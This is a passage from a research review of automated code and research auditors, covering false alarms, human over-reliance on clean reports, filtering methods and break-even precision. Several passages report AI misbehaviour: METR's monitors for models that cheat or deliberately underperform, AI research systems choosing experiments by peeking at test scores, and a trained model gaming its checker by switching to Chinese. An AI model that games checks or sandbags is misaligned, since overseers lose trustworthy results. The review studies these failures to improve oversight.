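Code review is closer to auditing, and there is one good experiment on it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small Java or Python programs with planted faults, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, change or delete. In a third condition, they received a review that the researchers had written to point out every planted fault but presented as automatic. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

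| | No automated review | Review by GPT-4 | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89% of the automated issues on average. They reported more issues with GPT-4's help, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted faults and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional issues. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

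The safest conclusion is that the automated reviews saved no time. Average times were higher with them, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers given a complete and correct review still spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, against 12 for those who wrote their own from scratch, which suggests that they checked the review rather than just signing it. The 89% could include false flags that developers accepted, but the study did not count how many of GPT-4's issues were false.

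Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have found few of the planted faults that it missed, which is a less obvious kind of rubber-stamping. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the developers with GPT-4's review had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have ended up with about 71%, but they ended up with 50%. The estimate is rough, since it mixes a mean with a median and the faults that GPT-4 missed may be harder for people too. These developers' comments also clustered on the lines flagged in the automated review. Across all reviews in each condition, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, and those starting from GPT-4's review on 371.

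Developers in effect treated the code without comments as having passed. A report with three findings can thus lead reviewers to check those three places and treat everything else as clean. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have done their own. That would keep their search independent, but it would not save time.

The programs had at most 528 lines, GPT-4 is now an old model, and each condition had only 24 reviews. Developers' tendency to look where the comments are could weaken with an automated reviewer that misses fewer faults, or grow stronger because people trust it more. Tufano and colleagues did not test this because the complete review left no planted faults for developers to find on their own.

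The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people check code less carefully when they are told a language model wrote it. It showed 32 practitioners short Python files written entirely by people, with some parts labelled as the output of a language model. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. Everyone knew that a device was recording their eyes, and the label named an invented tool that nobody had used before. The study therefore shows how people behave when they first meet such code, before habits have had time to form.

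### Approvals over seven months

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, used public GitHub data to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 code changes written by AI agents between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from about 28% in their first tenth of reviews to 43% in the last.

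This could mean that reviewers were increasingly rubber-stamping code or that the code was getting better. Coding agents improved quickly in 2025, and people may have learned to give them more suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, review time or the number of faults that reviewers missed. The reviewers were also judging code, not an auditor's findings, so the study provides no evidence about false alarms.

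The comments give little support to the idea that reviewers had stopped thinking, which should have made their remarks shorter or vaguer. The average comment was 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end, and measures of vocabulary, technical detail and concrete advice showed no steady decline. A comparison based on a language model's representation of the text did detect changes in each person's comments over time, in a different direction for each person, but people moving on to different parts of a project would produce the same result. Comment data would also miss rubber-stamping by reviewers who approve changes without commenting.

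Developers worry about trusting AI agents' code too little and too much. In a workshop described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 17 practitioners listed what makes large changes by AI agents hard to review, then voted on which groups of problems were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. When the researchers sorted the notes into narrower topics, five concerned a lack of trust and two concerned too much trust. One complaint was that an agent presents all parts of a change as equally certain, so a reviewer can't tell where to look hardest. An automated auditor that reports its guesses in the same tone as its best findings has the same defect. The workshop collected opinions from a small group and does not show how its members behave at work.

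### The trouble with an auditor that is rarely wrong

Cutting false alarms may reduce the cry-wolf effect, but if most flags are right, people may stop checking them. If the auditor seems good, they may also stop reading the work it passes. An auditor that raises few false alarms usually does so by raising fewer flags overall, so more of the faults are in the work it passes, which people may no longer be reading.

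The next table compares the auditor from Luo and colleagues with one that raises fewer alarms, which Dong tested on data tables. It assumes that one item in twenty is faulty. The two were tested on different material, so the columns illustrate two operating points and don't rank the auditors.

| | Many false alarms (Luo and colleagues) | Few false alarms (Dong) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 12% | 46% |
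| Faulty items that reach a reviewer who checks every flag | 78% | 46% |
| Faulty items that reach a reviewer who checks flags at random, as often as flags are right | 9% | 21% |
| Faulty items that receive a clean report | 22% | 54% |
| Clean reports that are wrong | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The noisy auditor is better for a perfectly diligent reviewer, but the quiet one is better for a reviewer who behaves like most of the students in Bliss and colleagues' study. The quiet auditor gives more than half of the faulty items a clean report, yet a reviewer would hardly notice, because 97 of every 100 clean reports are correct. A reviewer who read ten clean reports in full and found nothing wrong would reasonably conclude that reading them was a waste of time.

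Suppose a team used to read one project in five in full, and that a full reading always exposes the fault. If the team keeps reading a fifth of the projects that the quiet auditor passes, it finds about 11% of all faults that way, in addition to the 46% that the auditor flagged. If it starts to trust clean reports and stops reading those projects, it misses that 11%.

OpenAI tuned its automated reviewer to raise few false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI call over-reliance on it a serious risk and warn that teams could begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Changes that Codex writes there usually get a clean review. Even the best reviewer in tests by Yang and colleagues missed more than a quarter of the known bugs. However, OpenAI reports that fewer of its merged changes now need a later bug fix. It gives no figures, but if this is right, any loss of care among its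 developers has so far been smaller than the gain from the tool.

Experiments support parts of this argument. In Schuler's combined data, people checked less as an aid improved. Keller and Rice's participants judged a system as a whole, and Tufano and colleagues' developers searched less widely when they had an automated review. The claim that reviewers of research will see precise flags and conclude that the auditor also misses little is an inference. No study described here varied an auditor's false-alarm rate and measured how carefully people then read the work it had passed.

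Accepting flags unread is sometimes reasonable. A team that accepted all of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections in Wang and colleagues' hand-checked sample without looking would lose 4 of the sample's 779 valid numbers and save more than 17 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile if the only consequence is a rerun, but it is a mistake if an agent then rewrites correct code to fix a nonexistent fault.

Clean reports are harder to handle sensibly, because a fault that the auditor missed looks just like sound work until somebody finds it. Dixon and colleagues' students coped well with an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures, but unlike reviewers, they were warned about the misses beforehand and saw a red flash whenever they overlooked a failure.

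## How can false alarms be removed before a person sees them?

A filter between the auditor and the reviewer can discard most false alarms before anyone spends time on them. The filter might be a second model, a program that tries to reproduce the fault, a step that merges repeats, or a ranking that hides all but the top few findings. Each also discards some real faults, and the reviewer then sees those as sound work. A filter's quality therefore depends on two numbers, the share of real findings it keeps and the share of false ones it keeps. Together they show how much cleaner the list becomes:

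right : wrong after the filter = right : wrong before × (share of real findings kept / share of false findings kept)

A filter that keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones multiplies the odds that a finding is real by nine. If a filter worked that well on Luo and colleagues' auditor, precision would rise from 12% to 55% when one project in twenty is faulty. Nearly all measurements of such filters come from ordinary software.

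### A second model reads each warning

The simplest way to filter warnings is to ask a model whether each one is real, and Anthropic's code reviewer includes a step like this. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how many false alarms this removes at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent runs its own static-analysis tool on every code change. Developers read each warning, and a second person checks those the developer called false. The study used these reviews to label 433 warnings about the company's advertising software, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. All 433 concerned missing values, access outside an array or division by zero.

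Four models given only a plain question judged 40% to 55% of the warnings correctly. Calling every warning false would have been right 76% of the time.

The models did much better when they had more information. One method, LLM4SA, supplies hundreds of lines of code around the warning, including the functions that call the suspect code and those it calls. Another, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the failing operation. The model looks up other code as needed and judges whether those conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, the warning is false. LLM4PFA classified 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly, depending on the model.

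The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Filter | Real bugs kept (of 105) | False alarms left (of 328) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 328 | 24% |
| Plain question | 87 | 243 | 26% |
| Question with worked examples | 78 | 92 | 46% |
| LLM4SA | 76 | 36 | 68% |
| LLM4PFA | 92 | 19 | 83% |

Tencent's reviewers need about ten minutes to read a warning once. Reading all 433 warnings takes 72 hours, or 41 minutes per real bug. The LLM4PFA filter leaves 111 warnings, which take 18.5 hours to read, or 12 minutes per real bug kept. Running the model costs at most $0.12 per warning, but the filter discards 13 real bugs. With GPT-4o in place of Claude Opus 4, only about 6 false alarms get through, but the filter discards 26 real bugs.

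Du and colleagues note that companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, but none of the four versions kept that many. They suggest replacing one of Tencent's two rounds of human review with the filter. The warnings that every method misclassified came from unusually long functions with many nested conditions.

The filter's precision would also be lower than 83% in Tencent's everyday work, because the researchers left out warnings whose surrounding code was incomplete or out of date. With those included, more than 90% of the warnings were false. If 90% are false and the filter works equally well, its precision falls to 62%. The filter would probably do worse than that, because the excluded warnings have the least context.

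Du and colleagues say the model's explanation also cuts the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three. At that speed, checking the 111 remaining warnings would take about five and a half hours. The paper describes no experiment to support this reduction, and the ten-minute figure comes from interviews with five employees. Du and colleagues add that even partly inaccurate explanations help people find the problem faster. This may be true, but people can also be faster because they check less. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of the issues it raised.

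### A filter trained on developers' clicks

Filters are much better at judging factual questions, such as whether a program can reach a certain line, than at judging whether a review comment deserves a developer's time, which is partly a matter of taste. In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge the comments of an AI code reviewer at a large internet company. Developers there can accept, reject or ignore each comment. These responses cost nothing to collect as labels, but they are unreliable because busy developers also ignore good comments.

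The researchers started with 74,876 comments, split equally among accepted, rejected and ignored ones. They trained six versions of one model to tell good comments from bad. All six used rejected comments as the bad examples. The good examples were accepted comments mixed with a share of ignored ones, which ranged from 0% to 50% across the versions. Versions trained with a larger share of ignored comments were less likely to block a comment.

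Senior engineers then labelled a small set of comments by hand, 100 for one variant of the method and 1,000 for another. Among the combinations of versions that stopped at least 40% of the bad comments in this set, the researchers chose the one that stopped the most bad comments for each good one. They used this combination to relabel all the training comments, then trained the final filter, ConceptRM, on the new labels. The strict rule counted a comment as bad only if every chosen version agreed, while the looser rule required only a majority.

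The table shows how the filters performed on 1,000 comments on open-source code. The engineers had judged half of these comments good. Both ConceptRM rows use the 1,000 hand-labelled comments.

| Filter | Bad comments stopped (of 500) | Good comments stopped (of 500) | Share of remaining comments that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptRM, strict rule | 212 | 48 | 61% |
| ConceptRM, majority rule | 284 | 90 | 65% |
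| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed but not trained | 355 | 232 | 65% |
| The same base model trained on the raw clicks | 390 | 196 | 73% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ConceptRM with the majority rule produce equally clean lists, but Claude discards more than twice as many good comments. Training the filter on the raw clicks gives the cleanest list but loses 196 good comments, perhaps because the filter has learned to reject whatever hurried developers reject. The researchers prefer the strict rule because a blocked comment might have pointed to a serious fault.

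These filters are all much weaker than Tencent's. ConceptRM with the strict rule multiplied the odds that a comment was good by about 1.6, while LLM4PFA multiplied the odds that a warning was real by about 15. Part of the gap comes from the definition of a bad comment, which includes accurate comments about problems not worth fixing. A research auditor that reports thin documentation or unusual style would need this weaker kind of filter.

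### Models check alarms but accept reassurance

A model that judges a warning also reads the tool's report on the code, and might simply agree with it. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a version with a known vulnerability and the version after the fix. A model audited each function alongside notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true. Others were false alarms, which claimed that the fixed version still lacked the check that the fix had added, or false assurances, which claimed that the vulnerable version already had it. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

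The models mostly did not defer to false alarms. False alarms made no configuration significantly less accurate, and some configurations improved. deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions when given a false alarm, compared with 67% when given true notes about the same operations. It looked for the check reported as missing and found it.

False assurances did more damage. With them, the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat caught fell from 75% to 64%. Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. One model, qwen-plus, did the opposite on the main set of functions, disputing assurances more often than alarms.

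This matters for filters like Tencent's, which give the model facts from a static-analysis tool. If the tool wrongly reports that a check protects a line, the model may dismiss a real bug without looking. Records of AI-run experiments also contain many assurances, such as a code comment that the scaling uses only training data or a log message that the test set is untouched. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors of research accept these as readily, but they are probably susceptible too.

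Earlier alarms can also mislead an auditor. In *Audit Without Verification*, auditors often repeated the false suspicions of earlier agents. Liu and Gao's models had an easier task because each function was short and contained the check that the alarm had reported missing.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised accuracy on them from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the auditor the refuted notes, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be chance.

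Separate checking can remove many true alarms along with the false ones. When deepseek-chat checked each note on its own, it refuted 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true ones. Dropping every alarm it refuted would therefore multiply the odds of a remaining alarm being right by only about 2.6. The lost alarms may matter less than the 45% suggests, because this study counts an alarm as true if the function itself lacks a check, even if other code does the checking. Tencent's results still look like the best case for a second reading.

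### Demanding a result that anyone can run

Running code gives a filter firmer evidence than a model's opinion. The auditor must supply a test that fails, a command that crashes the program or a calculation that gives a different number. Ordinary code runs it on an untouched copy of the work, and if the predicted failure appears, the finding goes to a person. Ideally the code also reruns the test after the proposed repair, because a test that still fails may have nothing to do with the fault.

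Microsoft's security scanner, codenamed MDASH, uses separate agents to scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, merge duplicates and finally try to exploit the vulnerability, to filter out theoretical problems (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft reports that the scanner found 96% of past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. Both figures measure recall, not precision (the share of reported problems that are real).

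Some open-source projects also require outsiders to prove the bugs they report. The blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* estimates that requiring a way to reproduce the bug cuts the proportion of junk reports by a factor of ten. This is one programmer's rule of thumb, but it is plausible because an invented crash is hard to trigger.

A filter that demands strong proof can discard real faults. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes reports that Microsoft researchers sent to the kernel's developers after using MDASH. The developers had merged 38 fixes, while the researchers had demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. If the researchers had reported only findings with such an exploit, the kernel might have missed most of those fixes.

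This filter works well for crashes because the crash is itself the evidence, so nobody has to decide what the right output would have been. But many faults in research don't cause a crash, and the program gives the same wrong answer every time. Some of the repositories that Shen and colleagues reran reproduced the reported numbers even though the code did not do what the report described.

| Suspected fault | What to run | What the run leaves open |
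|---|---|---|
| The script crashes on an empty file | The script, on an empty file | Whether anyone will ever supply one |
| A number in the paper differs from the log | The calculation, from the log | Very little, if the log is genuine |
| Test examples also appear in the training data | A search for identical rows, then training without them | Reworded or slightly altered copies |
| The scaling used the test data | Training again, with scaling from the training data only | Whether a small change in the score is chance |
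| The baseline is too weak | The baseline, tuned as carefully as the new method | How much tuning is fair |

Rerunning an experiment to check a reported fault can take a lot of compute and still be inconclusive. Suppose a leaked test set raises accuracy by half a percentage point, and the score also varies by about half a point (one standard deviation) from run to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 16 training runs with the leak and 16 without. Even if the score doesn't change, the leak is still a fault, because the authors weren't justified in assuming that it wouldn't matter.

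When an auditor flags a baseline as weak, no experiment can clearly show whether the flag is a false alarm. A better-tuned baseline might close half the gap to the new method, and people would still have to decide whether the original comparison was misleading.

The test that comes with a finding can be wrong for the same reason as the finding. A model that invents a requirement, as Jin and Chen's models did, can write a test for it that correct code will fail. The failure shows only that the code and the test disagree.

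An auditor should drop a finding only when a check conclusively contradicts it, for example when the number in the paper does match the log. If the run is blocked, or no run can settle whether the fault is real, the auditor should mark the finding as unproven and rank it lower. Suppose that no run can settle half of the real faults an auditor finds. Dropping everything unproven would then reduce a recall of 78% to 39%, and the lost half would include most of the complaints about baselines and benchmarks.

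### Merging duplicates and showing the top few

Repeated findings waste time even when they are right. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a developer's account of experiments with AI tools, describes leaving a coding agent running on two projects during a holiday. The agent opened new pull requests every day because nobody had merged the earlier ones. By the time the developer got home, it had opened more than 120, which amounted to about five distinct changes. The underlying problems were real, though none of the fixes was quite right.

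A team can prevent many repeated reports by giving the auditor a list of its open findings, or by comparing each new finding with that list. Free text from a language model needs a looser comparison than the fixed messages of a tool like Infer. Another model usually does this comparison, and it can merge two different faults in the same function. If somebody then repairs one fault and closes the finding, the other disappears from the list too. Grouping similar findings under one heading, while keeping each description and line number, is safer than deleting all but one.

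Merging duplicate findings should come before any step that uses people's time or long computing jobs. Repetition is weak evidence that a finding is right, since a model can make the same mistake on every reading.

Most tools sort the remaining findings by severity and show only the top ones. This works badly if the auditor's most alarming claims are often wrong, as they were for Samsonau's tool. On the first set of papers, its critical findings had a precision of 24%, compared with 62% for the full list.

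A better ranking would order findings by the chance that each is right multiplied by the harm the fault would do. In Samsonau's figures, a critical finding is about a third as likely to be right as a lesser one, so it should come first only if the fault would be about three times as harmful. Leaked test data in a paper's main result probably meets that condition. The calculation needs a record of how often each kind of finding has been right, because a model's own confidence may not match its accuracy.

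A fixed limit on the number of findings shown hides the most when the work is worst. The AI research runs that Siow and colleagues audited had 13.2 reported violations on average, so a limit of five would hide about eight in a typical run. Five may be enough for a team deciding whether to discard a run, but a team that wants to repair it needs the whole list.

Losses also build up from one filter to the next. Suppose a second reading keeps 88% of the real findings, a reproduction step keeps 80% of those, and a limit on the list's length keeps 90% of what remains. About 63% of the real findings then reach the reviewer. If the auditor caught 78% of the faults, the reviewer sees about half of all the faults. This assumes that the filters lose findings independently of one another. If they all lose the same difficult ones, the total loss is smaller.

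### A person and a critic together

People can also filter out false alarms by editing what the model has written. OpenAI tested this early on with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and then wrote review comments as if they had spotted them (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The trained critic caught more bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

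Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones. But filtering false alarms this way takes people's time, which automatic filters are meant to save.

McAleese and colleagues also found a way to adjust how many problems the critic raises without training it again. The system writes many versions of a critique and forces each to quote passages of the code that it objects to. A reward model, which has learned to predict the critiques that people prefer, scores each version. The system then picks the one with the highest total:

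total = reward model's score + constant × number of quoted passages

Raising the selection method's constant makes it pick critiques with more objections, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, while lowering it favors shorter, more reliable critiques. A team could use a high setting when another filter follows and a low one when the critique goes straight to a busy reviewer. The critic was based on GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models, so its scores are more dated than the method.

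### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, described a pilot that used several of these filters in sequence. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, the AI scan produced thousands of findings, and the maintainers of six open-source projects privately received 99 vetted reports. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

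A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial in which Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate reports. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before the maintainers received a private report.

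| Point in the pilot | Count |
|---|---|
| Raw findings from the scan | Thousands |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 99 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed by 15 November | 55 |
| Fixes already in a released version | 14 |

商傳媒 gives no count of the findings left after duplicates were removed, but the time spent on manual checking allows a rough estimate. Checking took about two days per project, or 12 days in total. If this means 12 eight-hour days of one person's work, the researchers spent about an hour for each report they sent. If all seven worked on every project for two days, they spent nearly seven hours per report. At half an hour per finding, they could have read about 190 findings in the first case and 1,340 in the second. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so the earlier stages had probably removed a large part of the list before the researchers began.

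Maintainers certainly saved time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 to 60 minutes before any repair can start. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken maintainers 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while the 99 reports took at most about 100 hours, and probably less because they came with a suggested fix.

At least 55 of the 99 reports led to a repair, and the other 44 may still be waiting for one. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depend on the maintainers' limited time. Zhang similarly describes 59 kernel reports for which 38 fixes were merged. Neither share measures precision, since a correct report can wait months for a fix.

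The hand-checking would be hard to extend to many more projects. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes full scans of 230 repositories in three days, using an Anthropic model. At two days per repository, checking the results in the same way would take 460 days. In a research group, the people who would do the checking are also usually the reviewers the filter is supposed to spare.

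The counts also don't show how many real vulnerabilities the pilot discarded. A team could check a random sample of the discarded findings, but a small sample can't rule out many missed vulnerabilities. Even if all 100 findings in a sample were false alarms, up to 3% of all the discards could still be real vulnerabilities. Among 1,900 discards, that would be up to 57, more than half the number the pilot reported.

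## How many false alarms should an audit of research tolerate?

Every filter needs a cut-off, a chance of being right below which a finding does not reach a person. OpenAI's code-review team has published a rule for choosing one. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to show a finding only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × damage of a false alarm

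The cost saved is the harm the fault would have done if nobody had caught it. The cost of checking applies whether the alarm is true or false. The damage is any further harm from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary repair or a loss of trust. Trębacz and colleagues give no values for these terms and call their balance an "opinionated guess".

Write *p* for the chance that the finding is right, *s* for the saving, *c* for the cost of checking and *d* for the damage. Showing the finding pays if *p* × *s* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *d* is above zero, which is the same as *p* × (*s* + *d*) > *c* + *d*. The break-even precision is therefore

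*p* = (*c* + *d*) / (*s* + *d*)

If checking a flag takes half an hour and each false alarm does another half hour of damage, an auditor breaks even when 40% of its flags are real, assuming a catch saves two hours. If a catch saves ten hours, it breaks even at about 10%. The last column below gives the false-positive rate at break-even for an auditor that catches 78% of faults when one project in twenty is faulty.

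| A catch saves | Break-even precision | Wrong flags worth reading per right one | Highest false-positive rate that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 hours | 40% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 5 hours | 18% | 4.5 | 18% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 9.5 | 39% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 39.5 | Any |

In Luo and colleagues' test, 12% of the auditor's flags were correct, and the flags are worth reading if a correct one saves about eight hours or more. In Wang and colleagues' test, 89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections were correct, and they are worth reading if a correct one saves at least 38 minutes.

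The rule applies to each finding, and an average can hide findings that fail it. Dong's auditor had a precision of 22% after one reading of the Python exercises and 18% after eight. The seven extra readings added about 20 correct flags and 103 false ones, a precision of 16%. If a catch saves five hours, only the flags from the first reading are worth checking.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Google's 10% limit on false alarms among review-time warnings makes sense only if that harm is large. Suppose a warning takes one minute to check and a missed fault wastes half an hour. If every ignored warning counts as a false alarm, the 10% limit is the break-even point only if each false alarm does more than four hours of harm. Reading time can't explain that, but people paying less attention to later warnings might.

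Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured that loss among 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The clinicians' record system showed them reminders, for example that a patient was due a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

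If more reminders caused the drop, three per visit would lead to about 1.5 times as many acceptances as one, and a fourth would lower the total. Correct findings would then use up attention too, but the formula counts damage only for wrong ones. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in responses to six newly introduced reminders, but an earlier study they cite found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

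The formula also holds only if the reader recognises every correct finding. If the reader accepts only a share *h* of them, the break-even precision rises to (*c* + *d*) / (*h* × *s* + *d*). With *h* at 70%, the 40% in the table becomes 53% and the 10% becomes 13%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, simulated a reviewer who was right 70% of the time. A policy that allowed for the reviewer's mistakes sent them 37% of cases instead of 44% and cut the total cost by about a fifth. The reviewer's accuracy may also fall during a long session. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, got better results from a program that tracked how many cases a person had already handled, but their tired experts were also simulated.

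The chance that a finding is right is the hardest input to obtain, because a model's estimate of it can shift when the prompt mentions the losses from wrong decisions. Kudum and colleagues found that the direction of this shift differed between the four AI code reviewers they tested, so no single correction would fix it. GPT-5.5 running in Codex gave the most accurate estimates when asked about risk alone, but its decisions led to the largest losses when it was told that accepting a bad change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. Those losses were 3.7 times what rejecting every change would have produced. A team can avoid the problem by using the share of past findings of the same type that turned out to be right.

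### Why research might tolerate more, or fewer

Users may complain about a bug in ordinary software, but nobody complains about a leaked test set, because the program runs and the score looks good. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that described errors in machine-learning work across 17 fields. Data leakage appeared in every field, and the errors affected 329 papers. Most of these reviews covered only the papers' text, not their code, so the real number is probably higher.

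One fault can also spoil many results when an AI system does the research. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they studied chose which experiments to report using a score computed with access to test results, and favoured experiments that did well on the test data even when training or validation results were weak. Finding and repairing such a fault once protects every later paper the system writes from it.

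This supports a low break-even precision, but nobody has measured how much catching a defect saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time AI saves once people have checked its drafts, leaves each adopter to supply the downstream cost of a missed defect. In the environmental case study, sending doubtful cases to a person cost 3% more than full automation when the cost of a miss was set low, and 78% less when it was set twenty times as high.

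The main reason to limit false alarms is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a team produces 1,000 projects a month, 50 of them faulty, and has 40 hours to read flags at half an hour each. Luo and colleagues' auditor would raise about 324 flags. The team could read only 80 of them and, if it picked those at random, would find about 10 faults. An auditor that performs like the one Dong tested on data tables would raise about 51 flags, and the team could read them all in about 25 hours and find 23 faults. Luo and colleagues' auditor would lead the team to more faults only if the team had more than about 96 hours. A cap of five findings per item, like the one in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, would not help much, because 1,000 projects could still produce 5,000 findings.

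METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested monitors that look for runs where a model cheats or deliberately underperforms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. METR likewise considered this useful if people can review some false positives, but saw a lot of room for improvement where only a very small number is acceptable. At these rates, if one run in 100 is bad, 1,000 runs would produce 8 or 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones.

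Scientific objections are also often matters of judgement, which makes them slower to check. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared several ways of deciding which of 50 benchmark tasks for AI agents were flawed. The researchers' manual reading and a separate validation by Amazon AGI disagreed on 9 of the 50. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and the manual reading found no problem in 12 of them (a precision of 66%), but experts might also disagree about some of those 12.

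These arguments conflict less if the tolerance for false alarms depends on the finding. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions for each project, which can range from reporting only critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues note that pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook may do more harm than good. A research team could likewise accept a precision near 10% for suspected leakage in a paper's main result, but require much higher precision for complaints about an exploratory run. No study has tested such limits for research.

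### Checkers for machines and checkers for people

OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the checkers it uses to train coding models than from the reviewer whose comments its engineers read. A training checker scores a model's attempts, and the model learns to produce attempts that score well. The checker can receive extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions without guessing what a developer wanted. A reviewer with human readers has to work from incomplete specifications and keep those readers' trust.

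In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. One analysis predicts that if a checker's errors are random, a model trained with it learns at a speed proportional to the checker's recall minus its false-positive rate, whatever the base rate. On that measure, Luo and colleagues' auditor scores 0.48 and Dong's scores 0.44 on data tables. They would be about equally useful for training, although Dong's would send a human reader far fewer false alarms.

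*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained coding models with deliberately faulty checks. When the check passed 5% of wrong programs, the best test score was about the same whether it rejected 5% of correct programs (0.892) or half of them (0.896). The score fell to 0.781 when the check rejected half of the correct programs and passed half of the wrong ones. Nearly every setting had a single run, and the researchers don't claim a general preference for either kind of error.

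False alarms do more harm in training when they follow a pattern. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs because a model that learns to pass its checks may produce overly cautious or stylised work.

In research, the counterpart of the training-time checker would be an automatic stage whose output nobody reads. A false alarm there uses some computing time but no one's attention, so *d* is close to zero and the break-even precision falls to *c* / *s*. If the computing time for a rerun is valued at three minutes of a researcher's time, and catching a real error saves two hours, a rerun is worthwhile for any finding with at least a 2.5% chance of being right. Findings between 2.5% and 40% would go to the rerun, and a person would see only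 those that start above 40% or reach it after the rerun. Complaints that no rerun can settle, such as a weak baseline, would go to a person only if the auditor's past precision on such complaints was above 40%.

None of the studies described here has measured how this proposed arrangement performs on research. One risk is that the research agent sees the doubtful flags and revises its work until they stop, which would be optimising against an over-sensitive checker, much as a model does in training. A doubtful flag should therefore trigger a rerun but not a revision of the work.

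### What a team can measure

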